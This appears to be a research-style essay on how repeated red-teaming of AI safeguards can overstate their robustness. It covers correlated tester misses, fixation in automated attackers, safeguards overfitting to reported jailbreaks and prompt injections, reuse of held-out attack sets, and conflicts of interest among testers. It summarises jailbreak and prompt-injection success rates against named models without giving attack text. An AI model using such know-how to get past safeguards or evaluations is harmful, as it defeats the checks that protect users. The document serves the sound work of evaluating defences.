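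Uncertainty about the team has the same effect as uneven difficulty. Suppose a team's d is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, and nobody knows which. For one round, this is equivalent to a d of 0.7. Over two rounds, the chance that the team misses a weakness both times is 0.13 instead of 0.09, because a weak team is weak in both rounds. The chance that a weakness remains after two empty rounds is then 16%, even if every weakness is equally hard to find.

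### When the safeguards change between rounds

All of this assumes that both rounds test the same safeguards, which is rare, since developers usually ask a team back because they have changed something. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes earlier models of software diversity as essentially static and extends them to programs that change during debugging. In the extended models, debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

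The first problem with changing the safeguards between rounds of red teaming is that earlier results become weaker evidence about the current version. Suppose the team that finds some weaknesses more easily than others has had one empty round, and the developer then adds a feature to the safeguards. The change leaves any old weakness in place and has a 20% chance of introducing a new one, which the team would find with probability 0.7. After a second empty round, the chance that at least one weakness remains is 24%, compared with 19% if the developer had changed nothing. If the developer instead rebuilds the safeguards completely, the first round may provide almost no evidence about them. In that case, someone who again starts with a 60% estimate that a weakness exists would be at 31% after the second empty round, whatever the first one found.

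A change can also remove a weakness that nobody had found. Anthropic may have done this when it restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak. But an empty round can't show that this happened, so any argument that it did has to be based on the design of the repair.

Often the team finds a bypass in the first round, the developer repairs it, and the team finds nothing in the second. The bypass shows that the team could find a real weakness in the old safeguards, which makes this result look better than two empty rounds. But the developer has since blocked the attacks the team used. If those were its best attacks, its d for any remaining weakness could have dropped from 0.7 to 0.3. Starting again from 60%, the empty second round would then leave a 51% chance of a serious weakness, while someone who relied on the team's record and still used 0.7 would calculate 31%.

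## Why the same testers tend to miss the same weaknesses

A second round in which the same team finds nothing adds little evidence that the safeguards work if the team missed the same weaknesses both times. Sometimes a team misses a weakness because it is hard for anyone to find. But testers also know a limited number of techniques, return to whatever worked last time, pick up their colleagues' habits, and get bored. There is little direct evidence about human red teams that return to the same safeguards, so most of the evidence below is about programmers, bug hunters and attack software.

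### Mistakes that strangers share

Eckhardt and Lee's model explained why separately written programs might fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a version they trusted.

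Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 126 such tests, a figure that can be calculated from the test statistic in the paper. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Many of the shared faults were errors that a competent person could easily make. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more versions, and a preliminary analysis found every shared fault at both universities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a version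 with several faults that also appeared in other versions.

In red teaming, a weakness corresponds to a test input, and a tester who overlooks it corresponds to a program that fails on that input. If programmers at two universities make the same mistakes without talking to each other, it would be very surprising if one team's misses in May and September were independent. The result also gives reason to doubt that new testers will solve the problem, since 27 different programmers wrote the programs, which still failed together about ten times as often as independence predicts.

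The experiment is limited to one application, as Knight and Leveson stress, and its programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Writing a program also differs from searching for a flaw in someone else's. Some advocates of multi-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Red teams have far fewer than a million tests with known right answers, so a developer has even less chance of proving that two rounds had independent misses.

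People who attack AI systems also get stuck in the same places. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 11 tasks and 217 active participants. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last. The organisers presumably meant the last task to be hard, and some people may have run out of time. Still, many members of a red team drawn at random from these participants would have failed the same task.

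### Running out of ideas

A tester who doesn't know the right technique may be unable to find a weakness that other people find easily. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) measured how quickly individual bug hunters stop finding new bugs, using records from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform where organisations pay outsiders to report security flaws.

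Maillart and colleagues found that a hunter's chance of finding a k-th bug in the same programme falls roughly as 1/k^1.85. At that rate, for every 100 hunters who find a first bug, about 28 find a second and only one or two find a tenth. Across all the programmes combined, the chance falls much more slowly, as 1/k^1.05, so about 48 find a second bug and about nine find a tenth. This suggests that hunters who stop finding bugs in one programme often still have the skill to find them in another.

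Maillart and colleagues attribute this to each hunter's particular skills and way of thinking, which make some bugs fairly easy to find. Once those bugs are gone, the next one is much harder to find, because people can't easily change how they think. The number of bugs also rose as the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters received about 2.14 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise programmes to put their resources into recruiting people who have never taken part rather than keeping those who have done well.

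There are two reasons to be careful with this advice. First, Maillart and colleagues had no data on how many hours anyone spent, and a hunter who stops after two bugs may still have plenty of ideas but prefer a new programme with easier money. They found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened. A red-team contractor on a daily rate has less reason to leave, so the contractor's results might decline more slowly. Second, the comparison between programmes is rough, because large and popular products probably attract more hunters and have more bugs to find.

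The more recent *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which the number of successful attacks on AI agents rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. This seems to suggest that participants weren't running out of ideas, since successes per attempt should otherwise have fallen. But participants could adapt a strategy that had worked on one model for use on another, and the count of successful attacks includes these reused strategies as well as new ones. After a repair, a returning team can't rely on old attacks as much.

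### Going back to what worked

A tester with a week will sensibly begin with whatever worked last time, but may then fixate on it, producing variations on that attack and never trying anything else. Fixation is hard to distinguish from learning because both start with a success. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), most participants struggled until they produced their first harmful output, then quickly became more sophisticated and more successful. The study doesn't show whether they would have become stuck later.

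The clearest measurements of narrowing come from attack software. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one language model to attack another over 12 rounds and rewarded it only for success. The defending model also trained on the successful attacks. Tava repeated the procedure three times and measured how much the attacks written for the same harmful request differed.

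By the end, this spread was 37% to 39% smaller than for the untrained attacker. One family of attacks grew from 14% of the successes early in training to 63% late in training. Against the original version of the defender, the attacker's first attempt worked on at most 4% of requests before training and 58% to 85% after. Anyone who counted only successes would have seen steady improvement and missed the narrowing range of attacks.

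The narrowing took a while to appear. In two of the three runs, the spread increased at first, and none met Tava's criterion for reduced diversity at round 4 or round 8. If human teams behave similarly, which is very uncertain, two or three rounds of varied findings wouldn't show that a team is immune to narrowing.

The three runs used copies of one attacker with the same reward, but they ended with different mixtures of attacks. One family of attacks accounted for 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another, where several other families remained in regular use. Some of this difference may depend on which attacks happen to work early.

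Tava used fairly small models, and software rather than people judged how varied the attacks were. Part of the narrowing may also be due to the attacks getting longer. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, variety still fell by 28% to 32%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which may make the statistics look better than they should. People don't learn the way a model does in training, but many human testers work under a similar incentive, with a reward for getting through and nothing extra for finding a new way.

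Developers of automated attackers know about this problem. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated red-teamer for OpenAI's models, lists keeping the attacker from collapsing into a single style as one of its goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tested adding a reward for variety during training. In one setup, the attacker did slightly worse on the kinds of goal it had trained on but better on unfamiliar ones, which matter more when a developer wants to find something new. In another, the extra reward made training collapse completely, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

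An attacker can also be reliable without being varied. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compared AI models that repeatedly tried to break into the same vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite took full control in 85% of its runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 56%, but it took 98 different paths in 100 runs. Gemini Flash-Lite would be the better choice for confirming a known weakness, and GPT-4o-mini for finding unknown ones. A developer that chooses returning testers by their success rate may therefore get people who are excellent at confirming known weaknesses when it needs people who can find new ones.

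### Habits that a whole team shares

Colleagues on a red team train each other, share notes and use the same tools, so a team of ten people doesn't have ten separate sets of habits. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, found that their strategies reflected their organisation's priorities and constraints as well as their own creativity. A new recruit probably has fewer fresh ideas after six months on the team than on the first day.

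The developer can also make testers alike through the instructions it gives them. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 examples of red-teaming work and found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models, keeping everything else about the attacker the same. The attacker tended to succeed more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. It also did better when the instructions named the risk very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between.

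Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions limit which harms a red-teaming exercise can uncover. Their attackers were AI models, and people may follow instructions less literally. But if the effect holds even partly for people, a new red team given the old team's instructions may miss the same weaknesses.

### Boredom and familiar questions

Effort and memory matter most when testing is continuous. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from misuse low. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the model to fulfil them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent, and uses these curves to estimate how much work an inexperienced criminal would need to do. Testing continues after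 release, and testers may spend months on it.

Clymer and colleagues warn that red-teamers might become bored over time and stop looking for new attacks. That would be hard to see in the results, because a bored tester and a diligent tester facing excellent safeguards both produce a flat curve. If several members of the team lose interest or share a blind spot, their curves will be similar, and the developer may mistake this similarity for precision.

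Familiar questions cause a different problem by making the safeguards look weaker than they are. Clymer and colleagues note that in continuous testing, red-teamers will eventually get requests they have already fulfilled, so they'll know the answers. When the model gives a wrong answer, a tester who remembers the right one can spot the mistake immediately and keep pressing, while a real criminal may lose weeks acting on it. The tester therefore gets through the list faster than a criminal could.

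Testers who remember answers from an earlier round can work faster, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. For a safety case, this error is on the cautious side. It also makes a round that finds nothing slightly stronger evidence for the safeguards, since the team failed despite knowing what it was looking for. But the time saved can hide boredom. Suppose a tester takes 20 hours to fulfil ten requests in spring. In autumn, remembering the answers saves five hours and lack of interest adds five, so the tester takes 20 hours again. The developer would conclude that nothing had changed, although the tester was now much less likely to find a new kind of attack.

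Clymer and colleagues consider three ways to grade the testers' submissions:

- The developer keeps the answers secret and penalises each wrong submission heavily. This is the most realistic option, since acting on wrong information would also cost a criminal time, but it assumes that testers don't know the answers.
- The developer keeps the answers secret but lets testers submit without penalty, at most once every five minutes. The example safety case uses this option, which depends on the same assumption. Anthropic did something similar in a bug bounty.
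- The developer tells everyone the answers in advance. This makes the task easiest and least realistic, but it deals with the problem directly.

The third option also makes it easier to compare testers, because newcomers and returning testers start with the same information. But it doesn't give any of them new ideas for attacks.

### Which remedies address which cause

Clymer and colleagues propose several ways to keep a red team effective, including paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for maximising their risk score, so that they earn more when their results reveal more danger. The bonus addresses fading effort but does little for a contractor who is trying hard and has run out of ideas. It could also make fixation worse, because a variation on last round's attack is often the safest way to earn it. Tava's attacker narrowed its range of attacks under a similar reward. An extra payment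 for attacks unlike any the team had already reported would encourage contractors to try new approaches.

The developer also removes contractors who do much worse than the rest, to keep the others "on their toes". This too is a remedy for boredom, and it may get rid of people who were never very good, but it could also narrow the team's range of techniques. Suppose nine testers use related techniques and fulfil 40 requests each, all by exploiting the same weakness. The tenth works in an unusual way and fulfils only ten, by exploiting a weakness nobody else has noticed.

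A developer that chose testers by score alone would drop the tenth tester. If it then repaired both weaknesses but repaired the second one poorly, the tester most likely to notice would no longer be on the team. The remaining nine have a higher average score, but their misses overlap more, and the previous section's formula for double misses shows how quickly that overlap can cancel the benefit of better individual testers.

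Clymer and colleagues write that a diverse red team is generally desirable because it explores more ways of evading the safeguards. To preserve that variety when removing testers, a developer could first look at what each tester found that nobody else did. A replacement with a different background could also add variety, while a friend of the top scorer probably wouldn't.

The second pool of testers, from a public bounty, is the best remedy for a limited repertoire and shared habits. Bounty participants haven't trained with the contractors, and they earn money only by fulfilling requests, so bored participants have no reason to stay and pretend to work. Maillart and colleagues' results support bringing in such newcomers.

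However, the pool may be less varied than the number of participants suggests. In the competition to attack AI agents, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. If the same few enter every bounty, or also work for the specialist firms, the developer will keep getting the same testers. Maillart and colleagues also distinguish hunters who specialise in one programme from those who specialise in one type of vulnerability. A hunter who specialises in a type of vulnerability can be new to a developer and still bring a technique that its red team has already used many times.

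### Where the comparisons break down

Unlike Knight and Leveson's programs, which couldn't learn anything during the million tests, red-teamers can read about a new jailbreak and try it the same day. Clymer and colleagues would let them search the internet, read research papers and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a criminal could. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round up to the launch, which is the best reason to doubt that good teams quickly run out of new findings, but weaker evidence about whether they keep missing the same weaknesses.

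Teams also change through turnover, so after two years a firm with the same name and contract may have mostly new staff. A list of the individual testers is therefore more informative than the firm's name for estimating correlated misses.

A red team that has run out of ideas on one version of a model or safeguard may find new weaknesses that the next version introduces. Maillart and colleagues recommend that bounty programmes draw hunters' attention to major updates for a similar reason, because the changes contain problems that the hunters haven't met before. But the team has already missed the older weaknesses that survive an update, and a burst of findings in the new parts can easily distract everyone from them.

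Automated tools could reduce this problem or make it worse. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study with 11 participants, software rewrote attack prompts from the viewpoints of invented people. Some of its suggestions were unrealistic, but they still gave participants ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. A team with a tool like this can therefore try a wider range of attacks than its members would come up with alone.

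If every team uses the same tool, though, the teams may come to resemble each other, as programmers do when they learn from the same textbook. GPT-4o-mini's 98 paths show that one model doesn't have to repeat itself, but they all led into a deliberately vulnerable system, and they don't show that the model would find 98 different weaknesses. Two red-teaming firms with no contact could still miss the same weakness if both use the same model to generate their attacks.

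## How safeguards come to fit the attacks they were repaired against

Returning testers can also fail because the developer has repaired the safeguards specifically against their attacks. Suppose a team reports 40 bypasses in spring. The developer generates a few hundred variations on each and trains the model and its classifiers until nearly all of them fail. In autumn the same people return and use the techniques they know best, so most of their new attacks closely resemble the old ones. These mostly fail too, and the developer reports a large improvement. The improvement is real for attacks of this sort, but someone who uses different techniques might find the safeguards almost as easy to get past as in spring.

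This can happen even when nobody does anything wrong. The developer should fix what testers report, and testers should use the techniques they're good at. The problem arises because the developer uses the same people's attacks to make the repair and then to measure how well it works.

Developers know about this danger. *GPT-Red* warns that models quickly overfit to the limited collections of attacks used in training. They learn to resist the patterns they have seen but remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. OpenAI built its automated attacker partly because human red teaming can't supply attacks in the volume and variety that training needs.

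The results for GPT-5.6 show how much a robustness figure depends on where the attacks come from. The tests used prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads), which are related to jailbreaks but not the same. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a collection of human-written attacks from a 2025 competition. OpenAI had kept these attacks out of training, but people had written them to target older models. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for a copy of the same competition, just under 4% succeeded. On other attacks, datasets and a whole area of use that OpenAI had held back from training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

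Overfitting doesn't explain all of that drop. OpenAI trained on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half, and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible. Still, anyone who saw only the 100% score would have badly overestimated the model.

### One exploit, an attack class or the whole design

How closely a repair fits the reported attacks depends on what the developer changes. A patch stops one exploit, for example with a classifier trained to recognise it. Patches are quick to make, which matters if a jailbreak is already circulating, but an attacker who alters the exploit slightly may get through again.

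Repairing an attack class means removing the weakness that a group of bypasses exploits, so the developer has to understand why they worked. A good repair also stops variations that nobody has reported, but a repair can easily be too broad. A classifier that blocks every question about viruses would stop many attacks, but it would also block legitimate questions from virologists. On OpenAI's biology tests, the safety score for severe requests rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for Astra, while the score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

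A redesign changes the system so that the weakness no longer matters, as Anthropic tried to do when it restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak. This kind of repair is the least likely to work only against the reported attacks. But it adds new parts that nobody has attacked yet, so replaying old attacks is a weak test of the redesign.

OpenAI tested Astra's cyber safeguards in three ways that roughly match these kinds of repair. In its regression tests, none of the old cyber jailbreaks produced a qualifying result on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Systematic variations on established attacks produced no successful exploit either. The jailbreaks that did get Astra to help develop exploits came from OpenAI's search for new techniques.

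One would expect this if the repairs covered the old attacks and their variations better than unfamiliar ones. But the results are hard to compare. For the old attacks and their variations, OpenAI reports whether Astra completed an exploit on the benchmark. For the new jailbreaks, it reports only that Astra gave assistance, which may be easier to achieve. OpenAI may also have searched much harder for new techniques. One portion of its automated red teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, but OpenAI doesn't say how those hours were divided among types of test.

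Regression tests are also weak because an old attack can fail on a new model for reasons unrelated to any repair. OpenAI's researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, then replayed the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Some of the attacks failed, even though the researchers had left all nine models unchanged. A person may only need to adjust a failed attack to make it work on the new model, but a simple replay doesn't include that step.

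### The same problem with test sets

Machine-learning researchers have long faced a similar problem. They train a program on one set of examples and measure it on a holdout set, which they keep out of training. The measurement is reliable if nothing about the program depends on the holdout set. In practice, researchers look at the score, change the program and test again, so their choices gradually come to depend on the holdout set.

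Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect on data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each made up of 10,000 random numbers and a random label of plus or minus one. No method can predict such labels correctly more than half the time. They split the examples equally into a training set and a holdout set and simulated an analyst who did the following:

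1. The analyst looked for positions in the list of 10,000 numbers where the number seemed to correlate with the label in the training set.
2. The analyst kept only those positions where the correlation had the same sign in the holdout set and was large enough in both sets.
3. The analyst combined the 500 strongest into a single predictor and tested it on both sets.

Checking each correlation on the holdout set did not filter out all the chance correlations. The threshold was one standard deviation, so about 500 of the 10,000 positions should pass both the training and holdout checks by luck. The predictor scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%.

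A developer who tests safeguards with the same red team every round is like an analyst who reuses a holdout set, with the team's repertoire of attacks as the holdout set. After each round, the developer keeps the changes that stop the team's attacks. Some of these changes would stop other attackers too, and some work only because of this team's habits. The developer can't tell which are which by running another round with the same team, because the team still has those habits.

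Dwork and colleagues limit what the analyst learns. The analyst submits each result to a program that compares it on the training set and the holdout set. If the two figures roughly agree, the program confirms this and reveals nothing else. If they don't, it gives the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts the answer from a budget. Once the budget is gone, the program stops answering. The number of results a holdout set can safely check this way grows exponentially with its size, provided not too many are overfitted. In the experiment with random labels, this method prevented the overfitting.

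A developer can't repair a safeguard if it knows only that an attack worked, so it needs the details of some attacks. It could study those in full and learn only the overall success rate of the others. OpenAI took a step in this direction by splitting GPT-Red's attacks into a training half and a testing half. Even so, the testing half becomes a slightly worse test each time the developer changes its training in response to a result on it.

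There is also evidence that reuse can do less damage than the theory allows. Dwork and colleagues mention ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a case where competitors typically reused the same holdout set many times. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports results on new test sets for ImageNet and a second collection, CIFAR-10, which researchers built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy on the new sets was 11% to 14% lower for ImageNet and 3% to 15% lower for CIFAR-10.

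The models with the best scores on the old test sets were still the best on the new ones, and each percentage point gained on the old sets went with a gain of more than one point on the new sets. If the gains had come only from overfitting to the old tests, some of them should have disappeared on the new ones. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

If fresh testers succeed more often than returning ones, the fresh testers may simply be more skilled. The ImageNet result is less reassuring about the repair loop itself, because people who built image classifiers normally learned only a score from the test set, while AI developers train directly on the attacks that testers report. Testers, unlike test images, can also try a different approach after a safeguard blocks an attack.

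### What a held-out attacker can stand in for

OpenAI's published tests of Astra include fixed sets of jailbreak prompts that attack programs such as GPT-Red had written to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI ran them on the main model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in the product. The models refused these shares of the attacks:

| Set of prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
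|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI cautions readers to expect low scores for the earlier models, because the attack programs designed these prompts to jailbreak those models. Suppose an old model refuses 900 of 1,000 prompts, and the developer keeps the 100 that got through as a test set. The old model scores 0% on that set. A new model that is no more robust, but whose failures are unrelated to the old model's, would refuse about 90 of the 100 and score about 90%.

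The real sets are less extreme, since the earlier models refused some of the prompts in every set. But an unknown part of Astra's lead must come from how OpenAI built the sets. OpenAI published the cyber figures of 59% and 91.5% two days before the system card, without mentioning that the prompts were designed against earlier models. Anyone who read only that announcement would probably have thought the whole difference was progress.

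Astra's own scores are more informative, because an attacker that OpenAI had held out of training wrote half the prompts in each set. OpenAI's table combines the two halves, but the combined figures still give a lower limit on the refusal rate for the held-out half. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the cyber prompts, so even if all those failures were in the held-out half, it refused 83% of that half. For the severe biology prompts, the limit is 96.4%. This is good evidence that what Astra learned from some attack programs carried over to another.

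A held-out attack program resembles an unfamiliar red team in one important way, because the developer hasn't trained on its attacks, but it's otherwise a poor substitute. The prompts in these sets were fixed before anyone tried them on Astra, so the program couldn't adapt to Astra's answers. OpenAI chose the program and decided what counted as harmful. The program may also miss the same kinds of attack as the training attackers if they run on similar models. GPT-Red itself has had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, and its developers accept that people may find classes of attack that it misses.

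OpenAI addressed the lack of adaptation with another test, in which held-out attackers had longer conversations with Astra and adjusted to its answers. OpenAI says these attackers were quite different from the ones it used for training. When an attacker has 100 attempts, the model must give no unsafe help in any of them to pass. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist 100 in a row only 37% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models. But the attackers came from OpenAI's internal exercises, so the results still can't show what an outsider would try.

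Prompt injection tests allow a rough comparison with outside attacks. On the tests based on GPT-Red, the kind of attacker OpenAI trains against, the success rate per query fell 18-fold with Astra, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan, a red-teaming tools firm, had selected from its attack arenas, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

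The difference between the two measures probably isn't the main reason for the gap. If the 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to a fall from about 2.1% to 0.6% per attempt, which is still only three- or fourfold. The scenarios also differ, and Gray Swan may have picked unusually effective attacks. Even so, Astra's improvement looks much larger against the developer's own kind of attacker than against an outside collection of attacks.

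### Keeping attackers and repairers apart

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) advise keeping the red team separate from the people developing mitigations, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. The red team could be a separate group of experts inside the company or an external partner. Separation helps because someone who has built a classifier to stop certain attacks will probably test it with those attacks and may never think of the ones it wasn't built for.

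Shah and colleagues would also give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the mitigations, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might make. This makes the team more effective but may slightly weaken its separation from the designers, since testers who study the designers' plans can easily pick up their assumptions.

Hiring outsiders keeps testing separate from repair in the first round. By the fourth, the developer has trained on their attacks several times, and the testers may have discussed the repairs with its engineers every week, as UK AISI did with OpenAI in 2025. Although they still work for another organisation, testers who helped choose a repair know which attacks it is meant to stop and are likely to concentrate on those.

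OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of biological requests separately from its classifiers, so that the two layers are less likely to fail together. But if a developer trains both layers on reports from the same testers, an attack those testers never thought of may still get past both.

### Three success rates after one repair

Suppose a developer repairs its safeguards after a round of testing and then measures three success rates on the repaired version. The figures are invented, and the returning and fresh testers have the same access, time and grading.

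| Attacks on the repaired safeguards | Success rate | What the rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replays of attacks from the earlier round | 2% | The repair blocks almost all the attacks that testers reported |
| New attacks by returning testers | 10% | The repair also stops most new attacks by people with this team's techniques |
| Attacks by fresh testers | 35% | Capable newcomers with this access still get through about a third of the time |

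The 2% applies to someone who copies an old jailbreak from a forum. Calling the safeguards "98% robust" would be misleading, because attackers don't have to stick to old attacks. The 10% is more encouraging than the 2%, since it shows that the developer did more than patch individual exploits, but it is of little use for predicting how people with other techniques would do. The 35% is the best guide of the three for that, though real attackers would usually know less about the safeguards and might lose their accounts before they succeeded.

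The fresh testers may have succeeded more often than the returning team (35% against 10%) because they are more skilled, and not because the safeguards have come to fit the returning team. To tell which, the developer could have fresh testers attack the old version as well. Suppose the repair lowered the returning team's success rate by 50 points, from 60% to 10%. If fresh testers got through the old version 45% of the time, the repair lowered their rate by only 10 points, and most of the improvement against the returning team doesn't extend to new attackers. If they got through 85% of the time, their rate also fell by 50 points, and they are probably more skilled. Ideally, different fresh testers would attack each version, so that nobody brings lessons from one to the other.

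The developer should also check which testers produced the successes. If one of five fresh testers produced nearly all of them, the 35% mostly reflects that person's method, and blocking a single class of attack might remove most of it. Once the developer has trained on those attacks, it needs other fresh testers to measure how well the new repair works against unfamiliar attackers.

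## How a continuing relationship affects what testers report

A weakness that testers could find may never appear in their published report. They have to look in the right place, judge the weakness serious and write it down, and then someone has to approve its publication. A team that wants to be invited back can be lenient at any of these stages without lying. It might spend its last two days rechecking old fixes instead of attacking the part of the system the developer is proudest of, rate a borderline bypass as moderate, or agree to cut a paragraph from the report.

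Nobody seems to know how often this happens in tests of AI safeguards. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research on how conflicts of interest and biases affect AI evaluators' judgments, and suggests building on studies of auditors. The evidence so far is mostly the incentives testers face and the terms they accept, some of which are public. It doesn't show that any particular tester has softened a report.

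### Five threats to an auditor's judgment

Accountants have long worried that an auditor's relationship with the company paying for the audit could affect what the auditor reports. Their professional code of ethics lists five threats to an auditor's objectivity, and each has an equivalent in red teaming.

| Threat | In a financial audit | In red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor stands to gain or lose from the result | A firm hopes for the contract to test the next model |
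| Self-review | The auditor has to judge their own earlier work | A tester attacks a classifier they helped design |
| Advocacy | The auditor has promoted the client's position | A tester has told lawmakers that the safeguards are excellent |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too trusting | After a year of weekly calls, a tester accepts an engineer's word that a gap is harmless |
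| Intimidation | The client puts pressure on the auditor | A tester expects to lose access after a harsh report |

Only some of these threats grow with time. Familiarity takes time to develop, and self-review can't arise until a tester has contributed something to the safeguards. Self-interest may well be strongest in the first round, when a small firm badly wants a big client to hire it again. A new team will also want another contract, even though it has no past advice to defend and no friends among the engineers.

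Recommending fixes is useful, but it can lead to awkward self-review when testers later test safeguards they helped design. Suppose a tester finds a bypass in July and recommends a redesign, which the developer adopts. In October, the tester notices that the redesign has made a new attack possible. To report it, the tester has to tell the developer that the advice was bad. Some testers would report it at once, and one who cares about the redesign may even check it more carefully than a stranger would. But the developer can't easily tell whether its own tester would do so.

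The same problem can arise even when testers haven't worked on the safeguards themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions for outsiders: confirming a developer's tests, testing its safety claims by their own methods, and supplementing its staff by designing tests for internal use. Developers may combine these functions. A firm that designs a test in spring and confirms the result in autumn is judging its own design. The Forum asks assessors who replicate a developer's tests to stay independent of the development process, but it doesn't set a waiting period between roles.

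### Losing access

Intimidation can affect what testers report even when nobody threatens them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) draws on an account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. It also notes that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for legal protection. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) similarly describes evaluators as working in a lopsided power dynamic, without a uniform set of rules.

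Adan and colleagues examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. When evaluators designed the tests but someone else controlled the computing power, funding and model access, the evaluators were at most partly independent. This follows partly from the paper's definition, which counts a group as independent only if it can keep testing without risk to its access. The projects also weren't red-teaming contracts for frontier safeguards. But the paper usefully classifies resources by whether the provider can withdraw them at will. It therefore treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, and credits from an AI company as only partly under the evaluator's control.

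A tester doesn't become independent just by refusing a fee. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, takes donations and accepts no compensation for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But AI companies give it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering, and it couldn't do the same work if they shut it out. A red-teaming firm with a fixed two-year contract might have more freedom to displease its client than a volunteer whose account the client can close at any time.

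UK AISI's experience suggests that testers don't always lose access after reporting bad results. It published its six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI still gave it extensive access to GPT-5.6's safeguards. A small firm can't safely assume it would be treated the same way, because a developer would be expected to explain why it had excluded a government institute, while hardly anyone would notice if it didn't renew a private contract. But the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, which gives good firms some bargaining power, at least until more competitors appear.

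### What testers look for

Testers learn which findings their client welcomes. The client quickly thanks them for a bypass that engineers can reproduce in an hour and block with more classifier training. If they report that the whole approval system for trusted users is badly designed, the client may argue at length, especially two weeks before launch. After a few rounds like this, a team with 40 hours may still report real attacks honestly, but spend 35 hours on easily fixed bypasses and only five on the approval system.

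The developer can unintentionally encourage testers to defer to its judgment. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving adversarial testers documentation of known vulnerabilities so that they don't waste effort finding them again. But the documentation also shows which weaknesses the developer considers settled, and testers who trust the developer are less likely to check whether it is right.

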